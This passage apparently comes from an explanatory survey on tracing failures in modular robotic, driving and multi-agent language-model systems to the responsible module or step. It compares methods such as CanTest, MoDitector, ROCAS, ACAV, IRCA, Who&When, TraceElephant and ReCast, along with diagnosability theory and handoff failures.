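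Chen and colleagues tried CanTest on three navigation systems. To check the oracles, they took the failures assigned to each capability and replaced that capability's wrong outputs. Between 81.30% and 96.69% of the failures disappeared, depending on the system and the capability. These rates are high, but the definition implies that they should be 100%, because a failure is assigned to a capability only if correcting that capability's output already turned it into a success. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower rates for perception, memory and planning to early errors spreading to later stages, but that doesn't explain why a case would pass the test once and fail it later. Perhaps the same rerun can end in different ways, or perhaps the two checks replaced outputs differently. If reruns do vary, one successful replacement is weaker evidence than it appears.

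The test is also hard to run outside a simulator, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A real building has no expert program that knows the best route, so people would have to supply some of the correct answers. Someone investigating a drone's failure can feed the stored video frame and a corrected phrase to the grounder and see which car it boxes. But a drone following the right car would have flown somewhere else, and no recording exists of what its camera would have seen there. Unless a simulator can recreate the scene, the investigator can test only the first step after the correction and has to guess about the rest.

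In an ablation, researchers make one module worse to find out how much the system depends on it. People sometimes confuse this with the replacement test. Fu and colleagues also ran an ablation. Their robot normally follows the hand in the clip when it can't track the object reliably, and when they disabled this fallback, success on long tasks fell from 76.7% to 46.7%. This shows that the fallback is valuable, but it doesn't identify the module that caused any particular failure.

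### Judging each module by its own input

Like the deductions module in the tax program, a planner can produce a sensible result from wrong information. A tool that checks modules one by one can compare a plan either with the real scene or with the information the planner had. CanTest compares the robot's plan with the expert's route, so a sensible plan based on bad perception can look like a planning error until the reruns show that it isn't.

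MoDitector instead tries to evaluate each module relative to the input it received. For perception, it compares detected objects with their true positions in the simulator. For prediction, it compares each vehicle's predicted path with its true future path, shifted by perception's error in locating that vehicle so that the prediction module isn't penalized for that error. A plan counts as wrong if following it would hit an object where the earlier modules predicted it would be. Control counts as wrong if the car's actual position and speed differ too much from the plan.

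With these checks, Wang, Cheng and colleagues assign a collision to a module only if that module erred and no other module did, so they avoid choosing among several wrong modules. MoDitector searches for such collisions by changing the weather and the routes and speeds of other vehicles. It favors changes that bring the car closer to a crash, increase the target module's errors and reduce the other modules' errors.

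They ran the tool on Pylot in four situations: merging onto a highway, leaving one, and turning left and right at intersections without signals. With three hours per run, it found an average of 216.7 single-module collisions in total, compared with 79.0 for the best existing tool. Prediction accounted for 75.3 of them, planning for 71.7, perception for 55.3 and control for 14.3. These numbers come from a deliberate search for collisions, so they don't estimate how often each module causes crashes on the road.

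The researchers then used the replacement test to check the assignments. Correct perception eliminated 89.2% of the perception collisions, and correct predictions eliminated 89.3% of the prediction collisions. For planning and control, the figure was 100%. There are many acceptable ways to drive through an intersection, so the researchers had no single correct plan to substitute and used immediate braking instead. A car that brakes in time will avoid a collision whichever module was at fault, so the 100% figure shows that these crashes were avoidable but is little evidence that planning or control caused them.

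The rule has two other drawbacks. First, it leaves many failures unassigned. When the researchers ran one of the older search tools for comparison, 190 of the 265 collisions it found didn't qualify, typically because several modules had erred. Second, MoDitector looks only at the last half second before impact, on the grounds that earlier moments matter less. If perception missed a car two seconds before the crash and found it one second later, MoDitector would treat perception as faultless, even if the delay had left the planner with no good options.

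### Comparing an accident with a similar run that went well

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) needs only a second run in which the accident doesn't happen, rather than correct outputs for every module, which are hard to obtain. The tool replays the accident in a simulator and makes small changes to the surroundings, such as moving a truck or changing a traffic light, until it finds a minimal change that prevents the accident. It then compares the messages that the modules exchanged in the two runs.

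Some differences are noise, so the tool scores the difference between each pair of messages from 0 to 1 and looks for sudden jumps in that score. Starting from the control commands, it works backward through the modules, keeping only those whose jump came no more than three seconds before the next module's jump. The earliest module left is the "initial deviating module". Finally, the tool restores the original surroundings and searches that module's settings for the smallest change that would also have prevented the accident.

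In one example, a self-driving system called LAV stops abruptly in a roundabout. If the tool removes the red truck ahead, the car drives on. The first module to deviate is perception, which estimates from camera images the probability that the car should brake. The truck looks a little like a red light, so the estimate rises to about 0.2, and LAV brakes above 0.1. Raising that threshold to 0.2 prevents the stop.

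Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, involving either LAV or Baidu's Apollo. ROCAS found a responsible setting for ten of the types. In the other two, other vehicles hit the car from the side or behind, or the car had no drivable route and left the road. The researchers attribute these accidents to missing features, since no setting could have helped. Finding the deviating module first makes the search practical because it excludes 85.8% of the settings on average. The remaining search took 1.7 hours, whereas a search through every module found nothing in 12 hours.

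A setting that would have prevented an accident isn't necessarily its cause, though. In another type of accident, LAV stops because it responds to the wrong traffic light, and ROCAS prevents this by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. A car with that setting might drive through a real red light that its camera module scored at 0.8. In 200 further runs with the new settings, the cars completed more of their missions than before, but those runs were slightly altered copies of the original ones, so they may not have included situations in which a high threshold is dangerous. The underlying mistake in both examples is that perception misread an image, and neither change corrects it.

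### Working from a recording alone

Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *ACAV*, don't rerun anything. Their tool takes a recording of an accident, removes the parts that seem irrelevant, and flags risky moments using rules from California's driver handbook and traffic laws. Overtaking at an intersection is one example. At each flagged moment it works through a fixed list of questions:

1. Did the car decide that it could ignore the other vehicle? If so, the cause is a wrong priority prediction.
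2. Would the planned speed have avoided the vehicle where the car expected it to go, but not where it really went? Then the cause is a wrong trajectory prediction.
3. Did a risky decision, such as overtaking, put the car on a collision course? Then the cause is the planner's choice of maneuver.
4. Was the maneuver reasonable but the planned speed unsafe? Then the cause is the planner's calculation of the car's motion.
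5. Was the plan safe, but the car didn't follow it? Then the car was out of control, for instance because it skidded.

The later part of the recording shows where the other vehicles went, which gives the correct answers for prediction. This is a clever method because it needs no simulator, and an investigator of a real crash could use it too. But it works only if the car perceived those vehicles correctly. None of the five causes is a perception error, so the list doesn't cover a failure to detect a pedestrian.

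ACAV can report more than one cause for an accident. In an Apollo recording that Sun and colleagues describe, the car overtakes one vehicle near an intersection because it has failed to predict the path of a second. It then predicts that path correctly and rightly decides to yield, but too late, because it is already traveling at 39 kilometers an hour and the second vehicle is less than 14 meters away. ACAV lists wrong prediction, a bad decision to overtake and skidding as causes, and the engineer has to weigh them.

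ACAV identified causes in 93.64% of 110 Apollo accident recordings, but this figure doesn't measure whether those causes were correct. The researchers tested correctness on 1,206 recordings from versions of Apollo in which they had planted a fault. ACAV correctly identified the cause in 96.44% of the accidents due to prediction faults and 85.73% of those due to planning faults.

The researchers also tried ACAV on Autoware, another open-source driving system, but the recorded messages lacked two fields, one for the priority of each obstacle and one for the choice of maneuver. They filled these fields with default values, and the tool could no longer identify either kind of cause.

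### Several faults at once

A car's perception system is itself a network of modules. *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) studies a design in which ten modules turn camera images and laser scans into one list of tracked objects. A monitor that compares each module's output with the true scene will flag the faulty module, but it will also flag later modules that correctly processed the bad output they received.

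Interventional root cause analysis (IRCA) begins with a monitor that records four kinds of error for each module: a missed object, an object that doesn't exist, a wrong label, and a wrong position, size or speed. The method then draws a graph of the suspicious modules and their connections, replaces their outputs with correct ones in various combinations, and removes any module that proves not to matter. It works branch by branch, so it doesn't have to test every combination. The remaining modules form a "causal path", an ordered list of modules with the kind of error each one made.

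IRCA can replace several outputs together, so it can handle a case that the definition in Who&When cannot, where either of two faults is enough to cause the failure. The failure goes away only when both faults are corrected. Wang, Zhou and colleagues include this case in their definition, which requires that every fault on the path be sufficient to cause the failure and that the failure persist until all of them are fixed.

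IRCA achieved an average F1 score of 95.39% on real Autoware faults that developers had reported on GitHub. The F1 score falls if the method blames modules that were not at fault or misses modules that were. When the researchers planted faults themselves, IRCA found 89.83% of the modules at fault. They also tested it on Apollo and on a real vehicle running Autoware.

The definition excludes faults that cause a failure only in combination. Wang, Zhou and colleagues say they found none among the faults reported for Autoware, and they leave such cases to future research. The exclusion is still surprising for a system with redundant sensors. A camera and a laser scanner can make up for each other's misses, so some pedestrians should go unseen only when both sensors miss them, and neither fault alone would then be sufficient to cause the failure.

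### When the checks can't tell two faults apart

All of these methods except the first-bad-output rule need a correct answer or a second run for comparison. An older approach, model-based diagnosis, needs neither. Raymond Reiter gave it a general form in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987). Its inputs are each component's correct behavior, the connections between components, and observations of the system. If the observations are impossible when every component works, at least one must be faulty. A diagnosis is a set of components whose failure would make the observations possible, where every component in the set is needed.

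An investigator finds the diagnoses by first listing the conflicts, which are groups of components that can't all be working. A diagnosis must include at least one component from every conflict. The theory returns every diagnosis, and there may be several. This reflects the uncertainty more honestly than always giving one answer, but the investigator may not have enough evidence to choose among the diagnoses.

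Suppose the drone's only automatic check compares the operator's words with the car in the final box. If the operator says "the red sedan" and the box contains a white one, the alarm sounds, whether the parser dropped "red" or the parser got the phrase right and the grounder picked the wrong car. The parser and the grounder form one conflict, so each is a diagnosis. Examining the alarm more closely won't show which module failed, because both faults produce the same alarm.

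A second check, between the operator's words and the parser's phrase, would distinguish a dropped word from a wrong choice by the grounder. A dropped word would set off both alarms, while a wrong choice would set off only the first. Two faults are diagnosable, meaning the checks can tell them apart, only if they produce different patterns of alarms. Designers can work this out before the drone flies by listing the faults they care about and the pattern each would cause.

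Learned modules lack the description of correct behavior that Reiter's method requires. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) instead relies on comparisons between modules, an idea from research on computers whose processors test each other. It calls a system κ-diagnosable if these comparisons can always identify every faulty module when at most κ are faulty.

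A car might detect obstacles separately with a camera, a laser scanner and a radar, and raise an alarm whenever two of the three disagree. In this example, two working detectors always agree.

| Faulty detectors | Camera–laser | Camera–radar | Laser–radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Alarm | Alarm | Quiet |
| Laser | Alarm | Quiet | Alarm |
| Radar | Quiet | Alarm | Alarm |
| Camera and laser, making the same error | Quiet | Alarm | Alarm |
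| Camera and laser, making different errors | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Camera and radar, making different errors | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

The top three patterns are all different, so the car is 1-diagnosable. It isn't 2-diagnosable, because if all three alarms sound, at least two detectors are wrong, but the pattern is the same for any pair. A faulty radar also produces the same pattern as a camera and a laser scanner that have made the same error. Blaming the radar because one fault seems more likely than two assumes that the faults are independent, but in thick fog the camera and the laser scanner might both miss another car that the radar detects.

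### One failure, two answers

Different rules can assign the same failure to different modules, even when each rule is applied correctly. In the dropped-word example, suppose a white sedan and a red one are both in view. The operator accepts the box around the white sedan without looking closely, and the drone follows that car.

An investigator who uses the replacement test changes the phrase back to "the red sedan" and reruns the grounder on the same frame, which now boxes the red car. The parser is the earliest module whose correction prevents the failure, so the investigator assigns the failure to the parser.

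An engineer using the ROCAS method begins by changing the scene. With the white sedan removed, the drone follows the red one, and the engineer compares the two runs. The parser doesn't use the video, so its output is "the sedan" both times. The first output that differs is the grounder's box, so the engineer searches the grounder's settings. Suppose one setting controls how close the scores of two cars must be before the grounder asks the operator to choose. With a wider margin, the grounder would have shown both sedans, and the operator could have tapped the red one.

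Blaming the parser better explains this flight, because it accounts for the drone ignoring a word the operator said and shows that the grounder was not at fault. For repair, blaming the grounder is more useful. Parsers will probably still drop a word occasionally, and operators will sometimes say just "the sedan" when there are two. A wider margin could catch both problems, while fixing only the parser would leave the drone to guess the next time a phrase fits two cars.

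## How reliable are such assignments when the full record is available?

Developers who test their own system in a laboratory have the best chance of tracing a failure correctly. They can save every module's output, replay the video repeatedly, and rerun parts of the system. An operator has only seconds and an investigator may have only part of the log, so if developers' assignments are unreliable, those made by operators and investigators will probably be worse.

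### Developers and their own robots

*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that follows instructions such as "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray". The robot takes one stereo photograph of the table. A perception module uses it to estimate distances, identify the objects, build a three-dimensional shape of each and propose ways to grip them. A planning module computes the whole sequence of movements, and an execution module carries it out without any new images of the table.

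The researchers ran 173 trials on their own robot. It failed in 55 of them, and they assigned every failure to a cause:

- In 31 trials, the robot missed an object or lost its grip.
- In 13 trials, the system had the wrong shape for an object, which led to a collision. It wraps each object in a simple outline with no hollows, so a banana comes out much thicker than it is.
- In 6 trials, the vision-language model misidentified an object or drew a box in the wrong place.
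- In 5 trials, the planner found no workable plan in the time allowed.

This tally is useful to the developers because more than half of the failures fall into one category. But the categories don't match the modules exactly, because the grasping category covers grasps proposed by two different modules. Most proposals come from a neural network in the perception module. When that network has none for an object, a simpler method in the planning module supplies one.

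The tally has no category for execution, although Shen and colleagues write that grasping failures persist because the robot can't retry a missed grasp. They call this the system's most important limitation, and the most direct remedy they propose is to have the robot look at the table again after each step. The tally therefore attributes these failures to the grasp proposals, while the remedy changes how the robot carries out its plan. Both answers are reasonable, since the bad grasp came first and a second attempt might have saved the trial.

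The five planner failures could also have started in another module. Oversized shapes can make objects appear to overlap before the arm has moved, so the researchers made the planner ignore these false collisions. If an oversized shape still blocked every path in a trial, the first bad output was the shape. The paper's main text gives no rule for choosing among modules and doesn't report whether a second person would have agreed with the choices. An outside team ran many of the robot's other tests, but the developers did this analysis themselves.

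Fu and colleagues also graded their own system, but they state that they used the first-bad-output rule. They applied it to ten trials of each of three long tasks with NovaPlan, the block-stacking arm that works from generated videos. Tracking objects in three dimensions failed most often, at 20.0%, followed by depth estimation at 12.9%. Converting the hand movements in a video to real-world scale failed 6.7% of the time, and choosing and carrying out a grasp failed 5.9% of the time. Picking a video clip and checking the result of an action each failed 1.2% of the time. They assigned no failures to video generation, to outlining objects and hands, or to reasoning about recovery.

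These are failure rates for each module, so they don't add up to 100%. They apparently include errors that didn't end the task. The robot finished 76.7% of the tasks, and each task took two or three actions. If tracking had failed in a fifth of the actions and each failure had ended the task, the robot would have finished far fewer.

A vision-language model compared images from before and after each action with an image of the intended result, and it correctly judged whether the action had succeeded 98.8% of the time. Attributing a failure is harder because it also requires judging every module involved between the start and the end of the action.

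Da Mota Bruno, Sim and Hagiwara (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning*, gave ten household tasks to a Toyota service robot. One language model sorts each command into one of 28 types, and another writes the steps. The plan was valid in all ten tasks, but the robot fully completed only six. The researchers describe three of the four failures:

- The robot had to fetch a bottle of green tea, but under the room's lighting its vision model found no bottle, and the task stalled.
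- The robot had to guide a person identified by shirt color. The person stayed in view throughout, but the robot had not identified them when its 30-second search ended.
- The robot had to follow a waving person. Its estimate of its own position had drifted, so it stopped in slightly the wrong place and carried out the next step from there.

The failures with the bottle and the shirt were easy to attribute because the recognition step returned nothing or ran out of time. The drift produced no error, and the robot continued as if it were in the right place. Ten trials can show which parts fail but are too few to show how often.

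Da Mota Bruno and colleagues' verdict that planning succeeded also depends on what a plan should include. They suggest that, in a future version, the planner could look somewhere else after an empty search. If that were already the planner's job, stopping after a failed search would count as a planning failure too. As with the missed grasps, one module made the error and another had no way to recover from it.

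### Checking an assignment by repairing it

Chen and colleagues' tool, CanTest, goes beyond reading the record by correcting a suspect output and rerunning the journey. They evaluated the tool themselves, on three systems that other groups had built for navigating robots through simulated homes.

CanTest found about 730 failures across the three systems. Correcting the blamed capability's outputs eliminated about 88% of them. This share was highest for decision errors and lowest for memory errors.

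These rates are the best evidence from robots that an assignment identifies something that matters, but they don't show that each assignment was right. The corrected outputs came from the same reference programs that had flagged the errors, and the main text reports no comparison with human judgments. A route from the planning program, which knows the whole map, could probably rescue a robot whose error had another cause, much as emergency braking in the MoDitector tests prevented crashes regardless of their cause.

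The totals for each capability depend on how the researchers looked for failures. CanTest favors instructions that are likely to cause failures, and once it has found many of one kind, it shifts its search toward the others. In one of the systems, ApexNav, this search found more perception failures (72.2) than decision failures (59.5). When the researchers applied the same attribution method to failures from randomly generated instructions, decision failures (24.8) outnumbered perception failures (20.4). Even if every assignment is correct, a developer can't tell from these totals which capability would fail most often in someone's home.

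### Do different people reach the same answer?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* for a simulated household robot that moves between work areas to fetch, carry and place objects. The robot failed in 81 of 100 attempts. For each failure, reviewers had the video, the planner's history, the robot's recorded movements, and the true state of every object, which only a simulator can provide.

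The reviewers looked for the earliest error that the robot never recovered from and that prevented it from finishing. A failed grasp of a cup didn't count if the robot tried again and succeeded. If it never picked up the cup, the grasp was the cause, and the reviewers ignored the later attempt to put down a cup it wasn't holding. An AI coding agent, Codex, examined each failure three times and suggested causes, which three people checked against the recordings. They assigned 17 failures to task planning, 21 to navigation and positioning, and 43 to manipulation.

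The researchers then tested how consistent these judgments were:

| | Broad categories | Narrow categories |
|---|---|---|
| Failed episodes | 30, all from the basic system | 30, from several versions of the system |
| Number of categories | 3 | 11 |
| All three reviewers agreed | 26 | 24 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Majority matched the original label | Not reported | 27 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. In the test with narrow categories, the reviewers didn't know which version of the robot they were watching. Knowing that it had a new navigation aid might have made them hesitate to blame navigation. Most disagreements were over similar problems, such as whether the robot had placed an object badly or lost it on the way.

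The results show that people can apply this rule consistently, at least when they can see the true position of every object. The 90% match with the original labels comes from only 30 episodes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. Codex's suggestions may also have influenced the original labels, but the blinded reviewers worked from the recordings and mostly reached the same answers.

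The reviewers' agreement is weaker evidence that their answers are correct, because all three used the same definitions and recordings, and a poor definition would lead them all to the same error. For example, the manipulation category includes cases where the robot misjudged an object's position. All three reviewers could label such a case "manipulation" when an engineer would want to repair the vision module.

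The categories also describe stages of the task rather than modules. A language model does the planning, and a single network handles both navigation and manipulation. If the labels are taken at face value, 17 failures therefore belong to the planner and 64 to that network. The reviewers agreed closely on the distinction between navigation and manipulation failures, but that distinction falls within a single module.

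Wang, Li and colleagues have some indirect evidence that their diagnosis was useful. They left the network unchanged and added aids for each kind of failure, such as a memory of earlier images and a way to correct the robot's position before it reaches for something. Success rose from 19% to 47%. This suggests that the three kinds of failure were real weaknesses, but success could have risen even if the reviewers had mislabeled many individual cases.

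### Teams of language-model agents

Agents that communicate in text leave a written record of every step, and researchers have used these records to measure the reliability of attribution more directly. The Who&When dataset, the source of the earlier definition of a decisive error, contains 184 failures from 127 teams of agents. A program assembled 126 of the teams, each for a single question. The other is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents that browse the web, read files and perform other tasks.

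The three experts who labeled the failures needed 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. They had to follow each agent's reasoning and sometimes visit the same websites to see whether an agent had overlooked information or the information wasn't there. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and the group settled these by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then asked a language model, GPT-4o, to find the responsible agent and the decisive step. When the model read the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 8.7%. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first apparent mistake, it named the right step in 14.2% of cases but the right agent in only 32.1%. Random guessing would name the right agent in about 21% of cases and the right step in about 12%. The paper's headline figures, 53.5% and 14.2%, therefore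 come from different methods, and the one that was better at naming agents was worse than chance at naming steps.

The methods did better in aggregate. For Magentic-One, each correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible. That result could help a developer decide what to improve first, but it would not help an investigator explain a single failure.

### Recording what each agent received

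The Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they read. If an agent reports a wrong figure, the log may not show whether it misread its source or received the wrong figure from another agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concluded that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When cases from outputs alone. Some of the labels used to score other methods may therefore be guesses.

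The paper, which shares three authors with CanTest, introduces TraceElephant, a dataset of 220 failures. The failures come from Magentic-One, from the program that assembled the Who&When teams, and from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. For SWE-Agent, the parts that plan and use tools count as separate components. Each record includes the exact instructions and messages a component received, the results from its tools, and a description of the task and the system. The dataset also includes working copies of the systems, so researchers can rerun a failure.

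To measure how much this information helps, the researchers removed parts of it and asked an AI agent to attribute the failures. The agent could look up details in the record and had the correct answer to the original task.

| Information available | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs, plus the task and system description | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs, plus inputs | 57% | 23% |
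| All of these | 66% | 30% |
| All of these, plus reruns | 67% | 33% |

The paper's headline result is that full records improve accuracy by up to 76%, which is the relative gain for naming the step (from 17% to 30%). The relative gain for naming the component was 22%, so Chen and colleagues conclude that missing information affects step accuracy more. But in percentage points the gains were almost the same, at 13 for steps and 12 for components.

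The middle rows are more surprising. The inputs alone raised component accuracy by only three points and the description alone by two, but together they raised it by 12. This makes sense if attribution means judging whether a component did its job, which requires knowing both what the job was and what inputs the component received.

The agent proposed likely causes of the failure, restarted the system at those points and tested what would have happened otherwise. These reruns improved step accuracy by only three points and component accuracy by less than one. They mostly tested one step at a time, so a more thorough search might do better.

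Knowing the right answer to the task also helped. Without it, accuracy with the full record fell from 66% to 59% for components and from 30% to 26% for steps. Someone investigating why a drone followed the wrong car would normally know which car was the right one, but someone investigating a wrong answer to an obscure research question may not be sure of the correct answer.

### Higher scores in late 2026

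The Who&When and TraceElephant experiments used language models from 2024 and 2025. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a comparison that includes newer models and specialized tools. Its own method passes the log through a language model and, instead of asking for a verdict, extracts the numbers that the model computes internally at each step. A smaller network, trained on failures with known labels, then ranks the steps by how likely each is to be the original error. Its input includes how much each step differs from the average step in successful runs.

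The table gives the percentage of failures in which each method ranked the labeled step first.

| Dataset | Random guess | GPT-5.6 Luna, one step at a time | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, assembled teams | 16.4% | 32.0% | 45.4% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 5.8% | 19.0% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant, assembled teams | 12.6% | 29.4% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 5.9% | 15.9% | 27.0% |
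| AFTraj-2K | 11.5% | 54.4% | 84.1% |
| Who&When Pro | 25.7% | 63.6% | 91.4% |

ReCast scored highest on every dataset in this comparison, which included about ten other methods. Language models stronger than GPT-5.6 Luna were available by the end of 2026, so prompting alone may now do better than it does in the table.

The numbers jump in the last two rows because Jin and colleagues trained the network for AFTraj-2K and Who&When Pro on other failures from the same dataset. For the first four rows, they trained it on a separate collection of 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs. Who&When Pro also seems to be easier, since a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

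A company that had labeled many failures of its own system could perhaps train a tool that works well on that system. The tool would also learn the labelers' habits, so a score of 91% would mean that it usually gives the answer they would have given, even when they were wrong.

### Why the module is easier to name than the moment

Methods name the right agent more often than the right step partly because there are fewer agents to choose from. Magentic-One has five agents, but its Who&When logs run to as many as 130 steps. An agent also acts many times, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. In the longest logs, the step accuracy of the GPT-4o methods fell almost to zero.

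But the number of options is only part of the explanation, because people also agree less about the step than about the component on a measure that corrects for chance. The experts who labeled TraceElephant first worked independently, and their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Fleiss' kappa, was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step.

Early errors are a large part of the problem because they often look harmless when they happen. For example, an agent may divide a task badly, but nothing visibly fails until another agent searches for the wrong thing 20 steps later. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One failures, the AI agent found the decisive step 8% of the time when that step was in the first third of the run, 19% when it was in the middle third and 52% when it was in the last. The other two systems didn't show this pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that Magentic-One's long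 cycles of exploring and replanning delay the visible consequences of a mistake.

Jin and colleagues found a related difficulty inside language models. A model's internal representation of the step containing the original error closely resembled its representations of the step before it and the rest of the run. Little distinguishes that step when a model processes the log in the ordinary way, so they trained a separate network to identify it.

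Identifying the module that failed also takes different knowledge from identifying the step. Knowing what each module was responsible for can be enough to identify the module. Identifying the step requires judging when the run could no longer succeed, which depends on what else could have happened after each step. Someone reviewing the drone's video could be certain that the tracker had switched from the sedan to another red car without being able to say in which frame the mistake became irreversible. The exact frame hardly matters for repairing the tracker, but it does matter for deciding whether the operator had time to intervene.

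Finding the approximate step is much easier. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the labeled one, accuracy on the Magentic-One failures rose to 43% for the method that reads the whole log at once. ReCast ranks the steps, and in TraceElephant's assembled teams, its top five included the labeled step 78% of the time. An investigator could examine five steps by hand with far less work than reading the whole log.

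### One culprit per failure

All of these scores compare a method's answer with a label that names one agent and one step. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the most serious of several agents' mistakes can be subjective. A method gets no credit for naming another agent whose mistake was equally serious. When experts disagree about the label, an answer marked wrong may match the choice of an expert who was overruled.

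Who&When and TraceElephant define the responsible agent differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses the error. Under the Who&When definition, the first agent is responsible, because its error came first and correcting it would have prevented the failure. TraceElephant's rule assigns responsibility to the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. Jin and colleagues adopt the Who&When definition but test ReCast on both datasets, so some of its wrong answers on TraceElephant may be right under the Who&When definition.

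TraceElephant's rule is also hard to apply literally. Formally, it places the failure at the first step after which every possible continuation fails. But a language-model agent could still notice and correct its mistake at any later step, so that point may not come until the end of the run. In practice, annotators have to decide which recoveries the agents were responsible for making.

That decision would matter a great deal for the drone. In the dropped-word example, the operator, whose job is to check the box, accepts the white sedan. The parser is responsible under the Who&When definition, but the operator would be responsible under TraceElephant's rule if it treated the operator as a component.

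## Which failures belong to no single module?

The rules and tests so far are for finding a module that produced a wrong output, but some failures don't have one. Suppose the drone's detector draws a correct box around the red sedan on a paused video frame, and the operator takes three seconds to accept it. The tracker then starts from the same box in the live video, but by then the sedan has moved about 40 meters and a hatchback is in its place. The detector found the right car in its frame, and the tracker follows whatever the box contains, as it should. The failure comes from the unchecked assumption that the box is still current when the tracker receives it.

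In a handoff failure, two modules make incompatible assumptions, though each does its own task as specified. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) describes something similar in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Whenever the software reclassified her, it could no longer use her earlier movements to predict her path.

### Two ways for a handoff to fail

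In *DeepInsight II*, Li, Kang and colleagues at XPENG Robotics (2026) studied handoffs between the skills of a robot that shows cars to visitors. The robot finds a visitor, greets them, works out which car they are asking about, moves to a suitable spot and presents the car. The researchers first ran each skill by itself and recorded the conditions it needs to start, the signal that ends it, and the result an observer should see. They then sorted handoff failures into two kinds that need different repairs.

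In a boundary-definition problem, the modules use different criteria for the same boundary. For example, a robot's navigation module stopped once the robot was in the right position, but its greeting module needed the robot to face the visitor. Navigation had no rule about direction, so it could finish correctly with the robot facing the wrong way. In a separate test of this handoff, 8 of 10 attempts failed. The repair is to add a condition about direction.

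In an executability problem, the boundary is correct but the robot can't meet it reliably. To present the car, the robot had to stop inside a zone 0.30 meters deep, and its smallest step was 0.20 meters. That left 0.10 meters to spare, about the size of its usual movement error. Adding conditions wouldn't make the robot more precise, so Li and colleagues say its available movements must change.

They measured how often the robot ended up inside the required zone, depending on how many small corrections it could make after navigation finished.

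| Handoff | Zone | Smallest step | No corrections | One correction | Up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation to greeting | 0.40 m | 0.20 m | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Navigation to presentation | 0.30 m | 0.20 m | 6 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

One correction was nearly enough for the greeting, while the presentation needed all five. With five corrections, the two handoffs were about equally reliable, at 85% and 87%. Extra attempts can apparently make up for a coarse step if the robot has time for them. The rule that only finer movements will help certainly holds when the zone is narrower than a single step, but both zones here were at least one step wide.

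### Testing the diagnosis

Li and colleagues built a tool that labels these failures automatically by comparing what each module declared at the handoff with a separate reconstruction of what happened. Fixed rules check positions and controller states, and an AI model judges the images. The tool can also leave a failure unlabeled. Of 20 simulated runs of the whole task, 10 failed.

| Label | Evidence | Repair | Failures |
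|---|---|---|---|
| Termination error | The earlier module reports success but hasn't achieved its result | Change its stopping rule | 1 |
| Handoff-condition violation | The earlier module achieved its result, but the later one lacks a condition it needs | Add the condition to the handoff | 3 |
| Contract gap | Both modules report success and all recorded conditions hold, but the step fails | Record the omitted condition, or change the robot's movements if the zone is too narrow | 3 |
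| Skill-internal execution | The handoff was sound, and the later module failed at its own task | Improve that module | 1 |
| Execution-time invariant lapse | A condition held at the start but not throughout, for example because the visitor walked away | Keep monitoring the condition | 1 |
| No label | The evidence was insufficient | None | 1 |

Two of these labels still describe failures of a single module, which either wrongly reported success or failed at its own task after a sound handoff. Only the six violations and gaps belong to a boundary between modules. In six of the ten failures (not exactly the same six), the modules on both sides of the handoff had reported success, so a log of status messages would have contained no error.

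The researchers also ran eight episodes on a real robot, using only information the hardware could supply. The tool's outcome labels matched those of human reviewers in all eight. Three episodes failed or only partly succeeded, and the tool identified the same cause as the reviewers in two of them. These are far too few episodes to estimate the tool's accuracy, and the paper gives no agreement rate for the simulated runs.

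One of the real failures, at the greeting handoff, had features of both kinds of problem. The tool reported a handoff-condition violation, for which the standard repair is to add a condition. But the robot's estimate of its own position had drifted by 0.10 to 0.20 meters. This left a margin of at most 0.10 meters, no more than at the presentation handoff. A handoff that needs only a new condition in simulation may therefore need better position sensing in a showroom.

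### When every component meets its specification

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, had made a more general version of this argument in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). Most accident models explain accidents as a chain of events that includes a failed part or a human error. She argues that these models work badly for "system accidents", which arise from interactions among components that may all be working as specified.

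Her clearest example is a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had instructions to make the computer respond to any fault in the plant by sounding an alarm and leaving every control as it was. When it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it sounded the alarm and held the controls where they were. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere.

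More reliable components would not have prevented this. The replacement test would have nothing to correct, because every output was the specified one.

Leveson writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that interactions of this kind are becoming a more common and more important cause of losses. She also says that most software-related losses come from errors in the requirements, but the works she cites for this date from 1992 and 2012, so they provide little evidence about systems built from learned modules.

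One could reply that whoever wrote the specification is still responsible. Someone told the reactor's programmers to freeze every control after a fault, and an investigator can identify that instruction as a mistake. Leveson would accept much of this. She places the error in the system's design, including decisions about which component should do what, and expects system engineers to fix it.

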